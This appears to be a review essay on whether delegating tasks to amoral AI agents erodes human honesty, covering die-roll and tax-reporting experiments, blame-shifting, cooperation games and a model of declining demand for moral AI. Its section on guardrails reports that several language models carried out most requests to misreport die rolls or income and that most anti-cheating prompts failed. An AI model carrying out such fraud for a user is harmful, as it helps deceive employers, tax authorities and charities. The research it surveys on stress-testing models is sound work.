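# Do people lower their moral standards after prolonged interaction with amoral AI agents?

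## What it would mean for someone's moral standards to fall

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, such as filling in forms, negotiating prices and writing to customers. An agent is amoral if it feels no guilt or shame when it does wrong and doesn't worry about what others will think. Psychologists and economists have started to ask whether people who regularly use such agents become more dishonest, more cruel or more willing to tolerate wrongdoing. They have asked less often whether any change lasts after people stop using the agents.

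Suppose an employee files her travel expenses through an AI agent that will pad any claim. Her receipts from a trip add up to 310 euros, but she tells the agent that the total should be 400. It makes up the difference with taxi rides and a client dinner, without asking whether the dinner took place. If she works this way for eight months, has her moral standard fallen?

A moral standard is the line a person draws between acceptable and unacceptable. Someone whose standard has fallen might judge wrongdoing less harshly. In January she would have called claiming expenses for an invented taxi ride plainly wrong, and by September she calls it a bit cheeky. She might behave worse, padding her expense claims more often or by larger sums, or being less honest in tasks the agent never touches, such as filling in her timesheet. Or she might stop objecting when others do wrong. She would once have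 spoken up to a colleague who boasted about a fake hotel bill, or to the finance department, but now she says nothing.

People's moral judgements don't always match their behaviour. People often condemn something while doing it, and someone who never pads an insurance claim may no longer care whether others do. A study that finds a change in one, such as more cheating, has therefore not shown a change in the other, such as greater acceptance of cheating.

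It also matters whether the change lasts after the agent is gone. Suppose the company withdraws the agent and brings back the paper form. If her claims become honest again, the agent had changed only her situation, by making cheating quick and discreet. If she keeps padding her claims by hand, something about her has changed, but not necessarily her morals. Over eight months of padded claims, she has also learned that nobody in finance checks, and that knowledge might change her behavior even if her scruples are exactly what they were in January. Telling a lower moral standard apart from a more accurate estimate of her chance of being caught is probably the hardest measurement problem in this area.

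The expense agent never argues that everybody pads their expenses or that the company can afford it. If it did, and her views shifted, it would have persuaded her, as a cynical colleague might. An amoral agent can influence her only by leaving out the resistance a person might offer. A human assistant told to invent a taxi ride may refuse, hesitate, or do it once and not again. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. (Cruelty can cause the same discomfort.) For a human, the pay may not make up for this discomfort. A machine feels none, and without adequate safeguards it may simply comply. Developers can train software to decline such requests. That software feels no discomfort either, but its refusals restore some of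 the resistance, which makes it a useful comparison in experiments.

Agents also play different roles for their users, and *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research under four of them. As a delegate, the agent acts on the user's behalf. Researchers call this machine delegation and call the person who hands over the task the principal. As a partner, the agent shares the work, for example by writing the story to go with receipts the user supplies. As an adviser, it tells the user what to do. As a role model, it only has to act where the user can see it, so that the user takes its conduct as a sign of what is normal.

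The expense agent is mostly a delegate and partly a partner. Delegates and partners make it easier for people to do what they already wanted to do, and can do this without changing anyone's opinion. Advisers and role models work mainly by changing what a person thinks is acceptable, or what she thinks other people accept. Evidence about delegates is therefore of little use in judging whether machines change people's minds, and a finding that adults ignore a robot's bad example should not reassure a firm whose staff are delegating their expense claims.

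### How researchers measure a moral standard

The easiest way to measure someone's moral standards is to ask them. A participant reads about an act and rates how wrong it is, say from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). This measures condemnation directly, but participants give up nothing by condemning an act, so anyone who wants to look decent can mark a 7 and still commit the act.

To measure conduct, researchers prefer tasks with real money, and for lying they most often use the die-roll task. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the first number. The reported number set the payment in Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged students to roll several more times, so that the number left showing wouldn't reveal the first roll. They couldn't identify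 individual liars, but they could detect lying across the group by comparing the reported numbers with the distribution expected from fair dice.

Köbis and colleagues used a version with ten rolls, each paying one cent per spot. The average roll of a fair die is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 3.5, so an honest reporter earns 35 cents on average. Someone who reports a six every time earns 60 cents, so cheating can add 25 cents to the average honest total. Luck can make an honest person look dishonest. About 4 honest people in 100 will reach 45 cents or more, though the chance of rolling ten sixes is only about one in 60 million. Luck affects group averages much less, and the average for 100 honest people will almost always be within 1.5 cents of 35.

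The same reasoning lets researchers estimate how many people lied and by how much. Of the 389 first-time participants in the basic version of the Zurich experiment, 6.4 percent reported the roll that paid nothing. Presumably nobody lies to earn nothing, so these people were honest. Honest people roll each face one time in six, so the total honest share was about six times 6.4 percent, or 39 percent. Another 35 percent reported the best-paying roll, compared with the 17 percent expected by chance. Multiplying the excess by 6/5, to include would-be liars who happened to roll the best number anyway, gives at most 22 percent who lied as much as they could. Many of the rest lied by less. About 27 percent reported the second-best payoff, far more than one in six, so a fair number of people lied but claimed a franc less than the maximum.

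Köbis and colleagues point to studies in which behaviour in the dice task predicted wrongdoing in everyday life, including fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices.

Other experiments involve two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, two cooperators get 3 euros each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so anyone who cooperates in a single round gives up money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing, so a player who turns down a mean offer gives up money to resist unfairness. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) reports that responders in ultimatum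 games forgo on average less than 16 cents of each dollar at stake, whereas people in die-roll tasks that pay at most a dollar forgo about 38 cents.

Third-party punishment adds a bystander who watches one player wrong another. She has lost nothing herself, but she can spend her own money to reduce the wrongdoer's earnings. Of these tools, it is the closest to the case of the employee who hears about the fake hotel bill. Its weakness, like the ultimatum game's, is that a participant who stops punishing may have come to tolerate the wrong or may just want to keep her money.

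### Why people cheat less than they could

Abeler and colleagues pooled 90 studies that used die rolls or similar tasks, such as coin flips or draws from an urn, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On a scale from 0 (what honest people would earn) to 1 (what full cheaters would earn), the average was 0.234, or about 41 cents in the ten-roll version. People gave up roughly three-quarters of the available gain, even though they had no risk of getting caught. Raising the stakes from a few cents to 50 dollars made little difference. According to the website that presents the data, when people report many coin flips in a row, fewer than one in 20 claim the winning side every time.

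A simple dislike of lying does not fully explain this restraint, because it should not depend on who is watching. When Abeler and colleagues had a computer make the draw, so that the researchers could later see the true result, people exaggerated significantly less. After four such tests, only two of the many models they considered still fitted the results. Both combine the two parts of moral cost, a wish to be honest and a wish to be seen as honest. A small part of the restraint may not concern honesty. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi removed the die roll and let 34 people choose a payment between zero and five francs, five of them took less than the maximum, perhaps to avoid looking greedy.

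A related theory holds that people cheat for profit, but only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Its best-known support is a 2008 study by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely. They asked students to find pairs of numbers that add up to 10 in a series of grids, and then to report how many grids they had solved. Beforehand, some students wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while others wrote down the titles of ten books from high school. Among students who could cheat, those who had listed books claimed an average of 4.22 grids, compared with 2.77 for those who had recalled the Commandments. The moral reminder seemed to have eliminated the cheating.

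Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment under a protocol that the original researchers had approved, and did not reproduce the result. In the main analysis, with 19 laboratories and 4,674 people, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than those who had listed books, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. In the original experiment they had claimed 1.45 fewer. The replication is weaker evidence against the self-image theory than against the reminder, because students who could cheat after listing books claimed barely more grids than students who could not, so there was little cheating for any reminder to remove. If two minutes of thinking about the Commandments do not make people measurably more honest, then a claim that a few minutes with a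 machine makes them less honest needs large samples to support it.

The psychologist Albert Bandura asks how people with good moral standards manage to do harm. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) argues that a person's inner checks on conduct work only when something activates them, and that there are many ways to keep them inactive. He calls this moral disengagement. An earlier study by Bandura, Barbaranelli, Caprara and Pastorelli describes the main ways. People tie the harmful act to a worthy purpose, spread or shift the responsibility, ignore or play down the damage, and blame or dehumanise the victim. The employee could use any of these. She could tell herself that she travels on her own weekends and the company owes her something, that the agent wrote the claim, that nobody will miss 90 euros, or that finance rejected an honest receipt of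 hers last spring.

On this account, her conduct can get worse while her standard, meaning what she would condemn, stays the same. An amoral agent may make this easier because she can shift responsibility onto it. Guo and colleagues report that people attribute less mind to AI than to humans, respond to it with less emotion, worry less about their social image in front of it, and often treat it as a scapegoat. All of these would make it morally easier to cheat through a machine. Delegation experiments do find that people cheat more through some machine interfaces than when they act themselves. But moral disengagement does not predict, at least not directly, that the employee will lie on a paper form once the agent is gone.

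### What a decisive test would need

To settle the question, an experiment would have to expose people to the agent for weeks, or at least many times. The original die-roll experiment took less than ten minutes, which is long enough to show that a situation tempts people but too short to show a habit forming. Guo and colleagues still list the long-term effects of AI on morality as a topic for future research.

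A study would also have to compare people who use an amoral agent with people who use a scrupulous one, which refuses to claim an invented dinner, or with people who use no agent. The scrupulous agent is the better comparison because any software that fills in expense forms will make people check them less carefully, and someone who has stopped reading her claims may let errors through without having lowered her standards. If both groups use an agent, this inattention should affect them about equally.

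An experiment would have to measure how participants treat or judge other people later, when the agent is gone. Otherwise it would record only how they behave while cheating is easy, or how they treat software. Carry-over is a change in how someone treats or judges other people that is caused by an earlier interaction with a machine. Fewer studies have examined it than have examined what people do with the machine in front of them. A good design would bring participants back after a month and have them report dice rolls on a paper form, watch one stranger cheat another, and rate some expense claims. These tasks would measure conduct, objection and condemnation separately.

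Finally, the researchers would have to assign people to agents at random and measure them beforehand. Random assignment matters because people who choose an agent that pads claims were probably less strict to begin with. The baseline shows who changed and in which direction, but it can mislead without a control group. In the Zurich experiment, 111 people took part again in a later session, and the share reporting one of the two best payoffs rose from 52 percent to 77 percent, even though no machine was involved. Researchers who found the same rise in a before-and-after study of an AI agent could easily have attributed all of it to the agent.

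It is not clear why the returning students lied more. They may have decided that nobody gets caught. They may also have concluded that everyone lies. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked people to guess what others had reported, 12 of 41 newcomers expected an honest spread of numbers, but none of 19 experienced participants did. However, Abeler and colleagues shifted people's beliefs about others' reports by more than 20 percentage points without changing what those people reported themselves. In their pooled data, reports are even slightly lower when people report repeatedly. So experience with a chance to cheat can go with more lying or less, depending on circumstances nobody has identified, and an experiment on amoral agents has to distinguish the agents' effect from these changes.

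The effect may well be small, which would make it hard to detect. Suppose months with an amoral agent raised the average in the ten-roll task by one cent, from 41 to 42. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that in one round of the task, researchers would need about 460 people in each group, even if results within a group varied only through the luck of the dice. The real number would be higher because some people lie and others do not.

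## Delegating dishonest acts to a machine

An employee who pads her travel expenses can instruct her AI agent in several ways. She can dictate every line of the claim, including invented taxi rides. She can show it a colleague's generous old claims and tell it to write hers the same way. Or she can tell it to get her as much money back as possible, without asking how it will do so. All three may produce the same 400-euro claim, but only the first requires her to state a lie explicitly.

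Köbis and colleagues built versions of these three methods into the ten-roll die task. Their first study randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four groups. People in one group typed in their ten reports themselves. People in the rule-based group specified what the machine should report for each of the die's six faces. People in the training-data group picked one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from. In one set the reports matched the rolls, in another they were sometimes higher, and in the third every report was a six. People in the last group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35.

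The second study, with 801 people, was the same except that people in the three machine groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated whichever interface they had, although the researchers had predicted that more would delegate when the interface was vague, since a vague instruction makes dishonesty easier to excuse. Those who delegated were about as honest as the people in the first study who had to delegate.

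| Who reports, and how | Honest participants, both studies | Honest if everyone chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| The participant types ten reports | about 95% | almost none |
| A machine follows six rules | about 75% | almost none |
| A machine learns from one of three data sets | about 50% | 33% |
| A machine follows a seven-position dial | about 15% | 14% |

Köbis and colleagues propose that people find it morally easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the dishonest act. A principal who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to confront her own lie. One who turns a dial towards profit has asked for more money and left the machine to work out how to get it, so she can profit from false reports without stating one. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that explaining to someone exactly how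 to lie on a tax form feels different from telling them to keep your tax low and looking the other way.

This explanation doesn't account for the whole result. Honesty also fell from 95 to 75 percent in the rule-based group, where nothing was vague, which the researchers had not expected. People may find it easier to make one dishonest decision in advance than to tell a series of lies while seeing each true roll. Or they may be more willing to cheat simply because something else files the report. The design can't separate these two explanations, because no group wrote down its rules in advance and then reported the rolls in person.

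The 95 percent honesty rate is also unusually high for a die-roll task. In the studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled, people took about a quarter of the money they could have gained by lying. But here the die appeared on the participant's screen, so the researchers could check each report against the roll, and people lie less when someone can check. Anyone who typed a six beneath a picture of a two was plainly lying, whereas an innocent person might also set a dial to "maximize profit". Some of the fall in honesty may therefore occur because participants didn't want to look like liars to the researchers.

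### Did people who turned the dial mean to cheat?

Köbis and colleagues counted dial users as honest only if they chose the position at the far accuracy end, and counted the other six positions as partial or full cheating. Someone who set the dial at random, without reading the labels, would have had a one in seven (14 percent) chance of being counted as honest, and about 15 percent of users were. By this measure, the group's behaviour looks the same as carelessness. Carelessness is hardly a concern with the rules. There are 46,656 ways to fill in six rules with six numbers and only one is fully honest, so the 75 percent who chose it must have done so on purpose.

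The researchers ran two checks that bear on this problem, but neither fully resolves it. They repeated the analysis using the size of the reported rolls instead of the three categories, and the main findings held. They also changed the labels on the dial to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and got similar results. However, the relabelled dial still had only one honest position out of seven. A careless user would also look dishonest when judged by the size of the reported rolls, because the dial positions stood for totals of 35, 39, 43, 48, 52, 56 and 60 cents, and choosing among them at random gives an average of 47.6 cents, far above the honest total of 35.

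Better evidence comes from *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025), which reports a follow-up experiment by some of the same researchers using the same kind of dial. Of those who saw the accuracy and profit labels, 11 percent chose the honest end of the dial, 20 percent the midpoint and 31 percent the maximum. Random choice would have put about 14 percent at each position, with an average setting of 4. The actual average was 4.80, and with nearly 400 people in the comparison, chance cannot explain the difference. So many people did turn the dial up on purpose. But the 20 percent at the midpoint could include both people who were compromising between honesty and money, as some of them wrote afterwards, and people who just picked the middle. The 85 percent who "cheated" with the dial is therefore probably too high an estimate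 of how many people meant to deceive anyone.

Engelmann and colleagues tested whether people ask a machine for profit because they don't know exactly what it will do. If so, showing them should make them more honest. Half of the 788 participants got a table that displayed, for each dial position, what the algorithm would report for ten sample rolls. They tried 7.5 positions on average before settling on one, compared with 2.8 for people without the table, and they became better at predicting the algorithm's reports. But they did not become more honest. The average setting was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it, a difference well within the range of chance.

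Participants asked for less cheating when the dial's labels named it. For half of them, the ends of the dial read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". The average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56, the share at the honest end rose from 11 to 30 percent, and the share at the maximum fell from 31 to 20 percent. This suggests that people don't need to be ignorant of the lie, and that a respectable name for it helps them ask for it. When the dial was labeled in terms of profit, they could watch the machine turn a two into a six and still ask for it.

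Another reading, which favors the participants more than the theory, is that they took the label as a sign of what the experiment allowed. A researcher who offers "maximize profit" as a setting may seem to permit it, and participants who saw that label rated a high setting as more morally permissible than those who saw "cheating" did. They also felt more honest, and people in every condition reported little guilt. These ratings are a closer measure of condemnation than the dial setting, but participants gave them after choosing, when they had a reason to excuse themselves.

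Even when the dial's labels used blunt moral language, 70 percent of people chose a setting other than the honest end. By comparison, only about 25 percent of those who wrote rules in the original studies asked for any cheating. People seem more willing to exaggerate with a dial, and moral language only partly reduces this, perhaps because a small turn doesn't feel like doing something wrong. An expense agent with a slider for "how hard to push" would probably have the same effect.

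### Written instructions to people and chatbots

People now mostly delegate to software in ordinary language, so researchers can compare machines with human assistants directly. In Köbis and colleagues' third study, 390 principals did the die task in three ways, in random order: they reported for themselves, wrote an instruction for a human agent and wrote one for a chatbot. Afterwards they stated which numbers they had wanted each agent to report. By that measure, about 25 percent of the instructions were requests to cheat, about the same as in the rule-based group. Human raters who read the instructions judged that 40 percent were, so some principals may have hinted at more cheating than they later admitted.

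The people delegating the task did not ask the chatbot for detectably more cheating than they asked of the human. This suggests that people who would ask a machine to inflate their die rolls would also ask a person, and that their willingness to ask has little to do with the assistant being amoral.

The fourth study used a tax-reporting task instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income, of which 35 percent went to the Red Cross as tax. They kept any undeclared income untaxed, so evasion took money from a charity that most of them said they strongly supported. The 695 principals intended human agents to declare 85.0 percent of the income and machine agents to declare 82.9 percent. Neither human raters nor GPT-4 could detect this difference when classifying the written instructions. Köbis and colleagues note that a gap of two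 percentage points would still matter to a tax authority, but the effect is small and appeared in only one of the two tasks.

Human and machine agents differed far more than the instructions they received. In the die task, 975 people acted as agents and could earn 5 cents for each roll they reported the way the principal wanted. When the principal wanted full cheating, about half of them reported honestly and gave up the money. Across the two tasks, human agents fully carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of such requests, while machine agents carried out about 95 percent in the die task and about 60 percent in the tax task. The gap remained when each type of agent received the instructions meant for the other, which was done to rule out a difference in phrasing. So if the same principals made the same requests, replacing people with these machines would produce 1.5 to nearly 4 times as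 many completed frauds.

Principals may also seek out dishonest agents when they can choose. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, principals chose an agent after seeing its past die reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Apart from the small tax difference, this is the only sign in these experiments that people want worse behavior from a machine than from a person.

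#### Six attempts to make the models refuse

The machine agents were four language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. Without safeguards, Llama complied with 79 percent of the requests for full cheating in the die task, and the other three each complied with 98 percent. The researchers then wrote three messages to discourage cheating. The mildest was a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The second stated that reporting a die roll inaccurately is a form of dishonesty. The third was a ban that read "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed each message either in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model and users do not see) or at the end of the principal's request, which made six guardrails in total.

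In the die task, GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat under all six conditions. For the other three models, cheating remained the most common response in every condition except the one that placed the ban at the end of the user's request. In the tax task, the models were less compliant to begin with, and the milder messages also worked on most of them, though not on Llama, when placed at the end of the request. In that task, a system prompt reminder that misreporting income is dishonest had no detectable effect.

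Rahwan points out in the interview that people who intend to cheat won't add a ban on cheating to their own requests. An employer could have the software add one automatically, but would have to write a separate ban for every task in which staff might be tempted to cheat. General appeals to integrity would cover every task, but they worked poorly.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released these models in 2023 and 2024, and the researchers ran the guardrail tests in January 2025. The percentages describe those models and are weak evidence about the agents that people use at the end of 2026. Newer models are not necessarily stricter, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain. The findings about rules, training data and dials do not go out of date in the same way, because those studies used simple algorithms written for the experiment.

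#### What the principals were like afterwards

Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to interfaces, so their studies show that an interface can change what people ask for within minutes. But the studies included no later task to test whether delegating a lie changed how people treated others. The closest evidence comes from the tax study, in which participants did all three versions of the task in random order. If giving one dishonest instruction quickly made people less scrupulous, those who instructed an agent first might have declared less when they later reported their own income. The researchers found no order effects, but the study could easily have missed a small change, and one instruction is a poor stand-in for eight months of them.

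The sums were also tiny, as cheating on the die task could add 25 cents. Abeler and colleagues found that higher stakes make little difference to lying, but they studied people who report for themselves. Someone who delegates a 2,000-euro fraud has more to gain from ignoring what the software does, and more reason to worry that it has kept a record of her request.

After trying both kinds of delegation, 74 percent of the principals in each of the last two studies said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. The preference was strongest among the honest, but most of those who cheated shared it. It may be a sign of conscience, or at least evidence that trying delegated cheating does not make people want more of it, but delegation had also saved them almost no effort, since typing ten numbers takes about as long as writing an instruction. Expense claims and tax returns are tedious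 enough that people may delegate them for convenience and later find that doing so makes them feel less guilty about cheating. Köbis and colleagues expect total dishonesty to rise partly because cheap and easy delegation means more requests, even if each request is no worse than before.

### Who gets the blame

People are uncomfortable being dishonest partly because they fear what others will think, and economists studied how a go-between reduces this discomfort well before chatbots existed. In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), participants in an experiment could choose a fair division of money, choose an unfair one, or let someone else choose. Other players could punish those they held responsible. Delegating shifted responsibility for an unfair outcome onto the person who made the final choice, and this was a strong motive for delegating. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha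 and colleagues review this work in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) and add that many more people delegated when punishment was possible. They also describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who delegated tended to pick the agents who would give away the least.

A human delegate can choose to be fair. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, removed that option by letting the go-between choose only between two unfair outcomes. Players who made a selfish choice through this powerless person were still punished less, and earned more, than those who made it directly. The go-between received some of the blame, but not when they could only start a random draw. Apparently people blame an intermediary only if it seems to be deciding something. A program that applies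 six rules barely seems to do that, but a chatbot that writes a plausible story about a client dinner might.

It is unsettled whether onlookers blame people less for acting through a machine. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, cite earlier work in which delegating to a machine helped people avoid punishment more easily than delegating to another human did. By contrast, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people judged an unfair division of money to be even less appropriate when it came from a machine acting for someone than when it came from a human. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because the second paper measured what people consider socially appropriate, and someone can disapprove of an offer without paying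 to punish the person behind it. But they do suggest that the employee should not count on her colleagues to blame the software.

The distinction also limits what the older experiments can explain. The die task had no victim in the room and nobody who could punish the participants. If people cheated more through the dial, they were escaping their own disapproval or the imagined disapproval of the researchers. They could do so even if everyone else would have held them fully responsible.

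### When delegating makes people more cooperative

Other experiments have found that people behave better when they act through a machine. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) studied dilemmas involving self-driving vehicles, in which a selfish choice benefits the individual but harms the group. People who programmed a vehicle in advance chose more cooperatively than people who made the choices themselves as drivers. The researchers attribute this to programming making the short-term reward for selfishness less salient. The sample was large for such work, at 1,225 volunteers according to a USC Institute for Creative Technologies press release, *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

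The effect of delegating to a machine may have little to do with the machine itself. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe a related study by de Melo in which people were fairer when they acted through machines than when they dealt with others directly. People were also fairer when they had to say before the game what they would do in each possible situation, with no mention of programming an agent.

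Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested delegation with a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Each of six players starts with 40 units of money and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, there is a 90 percent chance that they all lose it. In one version, participants chose one of five agents, identified only by letters, to play for them and then had to watch what it did. In another, they set the agent's rules themselves. Eight of the 12 groups in which people played for themselves reached the target, compared with 20 of the 23 groups in the two versions with agents.

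The researchers describe the agents as commitment devices, which hold people to a plan. A player who intends to contribute may stop when she sees others holding back, out of anger or fear of being exploited, but an agent chosen in advance carries on. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because if delegation had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large in its favour about one time in six. Contributing is also a weak test of morality in this game, since even a selfish player should want the group to reach the target. Someone who pays her fair share of 20 keeps 20 if the group succeeds, while someone who pays nothing in a group that fails is left with 4 on average.

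Terrucha and colleagues tested the same idea with 460 people in 115 groups of four, and lowered the risk of loss to 50 percent. A group that gave nothing could now expect to do as well on average as one in which everybody contributed a fair share, so self-interest no longer favored either choice. People who delegated contributed something in more of the rounds, but their groups were not more successful. When players could choose among three amounts in each round, delegating made no significant difference to success, and groups with agents overshot the target of 80 by about 12 units on average in the first game. When players could choose among five amounts, 91 percent of the groups that played in person succeeded, and the groups with agents did significantly worse. Contributions were also less equal in groups with agents. The delegators seem to have been willing to contribute, but they could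 not adjust the amounts once the game had started.

In these games, unlike in the die task, the other players are real people who share in the outcome, and nobody has to lie. The principal also chooses a course of action for the machine, whereas the dial lets her name a result and leave the method open. The timing of the decision probably matters less than these differences, because the rule-based group in the die task also decided everything in advance, just like people who programmed a vehicle, and became less honest.

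My best guess at reconciling the two sets of results would start from what delegation takes away.

In the cooperation games, delegation removes immediate emotional reactions, including the anger at free riders that makes people stop contributing. In the die task, which provokes no such anger, it removes the discomfort of typing a false number. If this is right, the same agent could make the employee more patient when negotiating with a supplier and less honest in her expense claims, without changing her character.

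### A population can change although nobody in it does

Delegation could also change the number of honest people without making any individual more or less honest. Ao and Wu (2026) show how this can happen in a mathematical model in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, where the problem starts with a scrupulous machine.

In Ao and Wu's model, randomly paired people play one round of the prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. The illustrative payoffs match the earlier example: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate. Players can't see each other's type. Each picks either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which can cooperate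 or defect, and sees which AI the other picked before acting.

Without AI, a conditional cooperator who expects a share q of others to cooperate gets 6q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is worth it only if q is at least one half. If conditional cooperators make up 40 percent of the population, they all defect and everyone earns 1, so their willingness to cooperate never shows in their behavior.

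The moral AI changes this because adopting it is a promise that others can see. A conditional cooperator who adopts it gains 5 when she meets another conditional cooperator, because both now cooperate instead of defecting, and loses 1 when she meets a selfish person. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, the first adopter gains on average when 5x is greater than 1 − x, or when x is above one sixth. In general, the cutoff is (P − S) / (R + b − S), where P is the payoff from mutual defection, S the payoff of a lone cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and b the extra satisfaction.

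When 40 percent of people in the model are conditional cooperators, 70 percent of those cooperators adopt the moral AI. Conditional cooperators then earn about 1.31 in money on average, and selfish people, who keep the unconstrained AI and exploit the adopters, earn 2.12. Both groups earned 1 before. But Ao and Wu assume that preferences that earn more money slowly become more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. As it falls, fewer of them find the moral AI worthwhile, and the decline stops only near one sixth, where nobody uses it and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40 percent.

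No individual becomes less moral during this decline, and Ao and Wu state that they are not modelling moral erosion within individuals. A survey of a new sample of people every ten years would still show falling standards. Researchers could distinguish this process from one in which using the machines changed people only by following the same people over time.

The model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and its pessimistic result depends on the assumption that money determines which dispositions spread. It leaves out upbringing, law and reputation, and its players never meet the same person twice. The decline still occurs when some other assumptions are relaxed. If players can see which AI the other is using only 80 percent of the time, the promise is worth less, people abandon the moral AI sooner, and the decline stops at about 21 percent. If the moral AI has a fault that lets its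 user defect one time in ten, it becomes slightly more attractive to its users, and the decline continues to about 16 percent.

Letting people refuse to deal with each other makes a bigger difference. In one resulting equilibrium, everyone adopts the moral AI, including selfish people, because its users turn away anyone without it. Both types then earn the same, and the decline stops. In other equilibria, selfish people still earn more, and the model does not determine which equilibrium a society would reach.

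## Cheating and exploiting machines

Suppose the company replaces the clerk who checks expense claims with an AI system. The employee no longer has an agent of her own, so she enters the invented client dinner herself. In the delegation experiments, people used a machine to deceive someone else, but here the machine is the one being deceived. The question is whether people behave worse towards it than towards a person in the same position.

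Her lie doesn't harm the machine, because the company pays for the dinner. The machine only replaces the clerk she would have lied to. Economic games can also make the machine the victim, so that a selfish choice reduces only the machine's winnings. People might behave worse in both situations, but for different reasons. They might lie more freely to a machine because no person is hearing the lie, and take more from a machine because they think it has nothing to lose.

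### Lying when nobody is listening

In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results, and paid two Swiss francs for each winning toss. Some students reported to an experimenter, either on a Skype call without video or in a text chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. Nobody could check an individual student's report, and the researchers promised not to ask about the reports.

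Honest students would win half their tosses on average, but those who used the form reported winning 61.7 percent. The extra 11.7 points must have come from the 50 percent of tosses that lost, so these students lied about roughly 23 percent of their losing tosses (11.7 / 50). The rate was 20 percent with the voice system, 12 percent in the chat and 8 percent on the call. Students therefore cheated about three times as much on the form as on the phone to a person, and a recorded human voice did little to restrain them. The difference between the form and the call came to about 1.60 francs per student.

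Students who reported to a person lied, but they kept their lies believable. Reports of six or seven wins were about equally common whether a person or a machine received them. Reports of eight or more, which only 5.5 percent of honest people would make, came from 8.4 percent of students who dealt with a person and 20.9 percent of those who dealt with a machine. This suggests the students cared about looking honest. Concern for the victim can't explain the difference, because the same researchers paid the winnings in every condition.

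People don't always cheat more when they report to a machine. Maréchal and colleagues mention two earlier experiments that found no significant difference between reporting by telephone and by computer, and another in which a humanoid robot that monitored participants reduced cheating about as much as a human observer did. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also cites work in which a robot or a digital avatar reduced cheating. The voice system that the researchers tested in Zurich in 2014 could only prompt students for their results. An AI system that questions a claim, for example by replying that 90 euros seems a lot for a client dinner, might feel more like an observer. If so, the Zurich result would exaggerate how freely people lie to current software.

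In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues had 380 new participants report ten tosses on an online form, then choose whether to report another ten on a form or by calling the experimenter. Each additional win reported in the first round made someone 3.8 percentage points more likely to choose the form, so a person who had reported nine wins was about 15 points more likely to choose it than one who had reported five. The researchers suggest that firms could offer customers both channels and audit those who avoid talking to a person. But almost half of the participants chose the form, many of them presumably because they disliked phone calls, so the choice is weak evidence that any one customer is dishonest. The pattern across the whole group is still a reason for experimenters to assign people to machines at random, because dishonest people may otherwise seek the machines out.

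*Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (Giroux, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes three studies of whether shoppers would report a checkout error. Shoppers were less willing to report it to an AI checkout or a self-checkout machine than to a human cashier, and the less humanlike they considered the machine, the less willing they were. The difference was explained by lower guilt, but not by lower empathy or by beliefs that the mistake was harder to detect or less preventable. However, the studies measured only what shoppers intended to do, and people who say they would correct a bill may not do so with a queue behind them.

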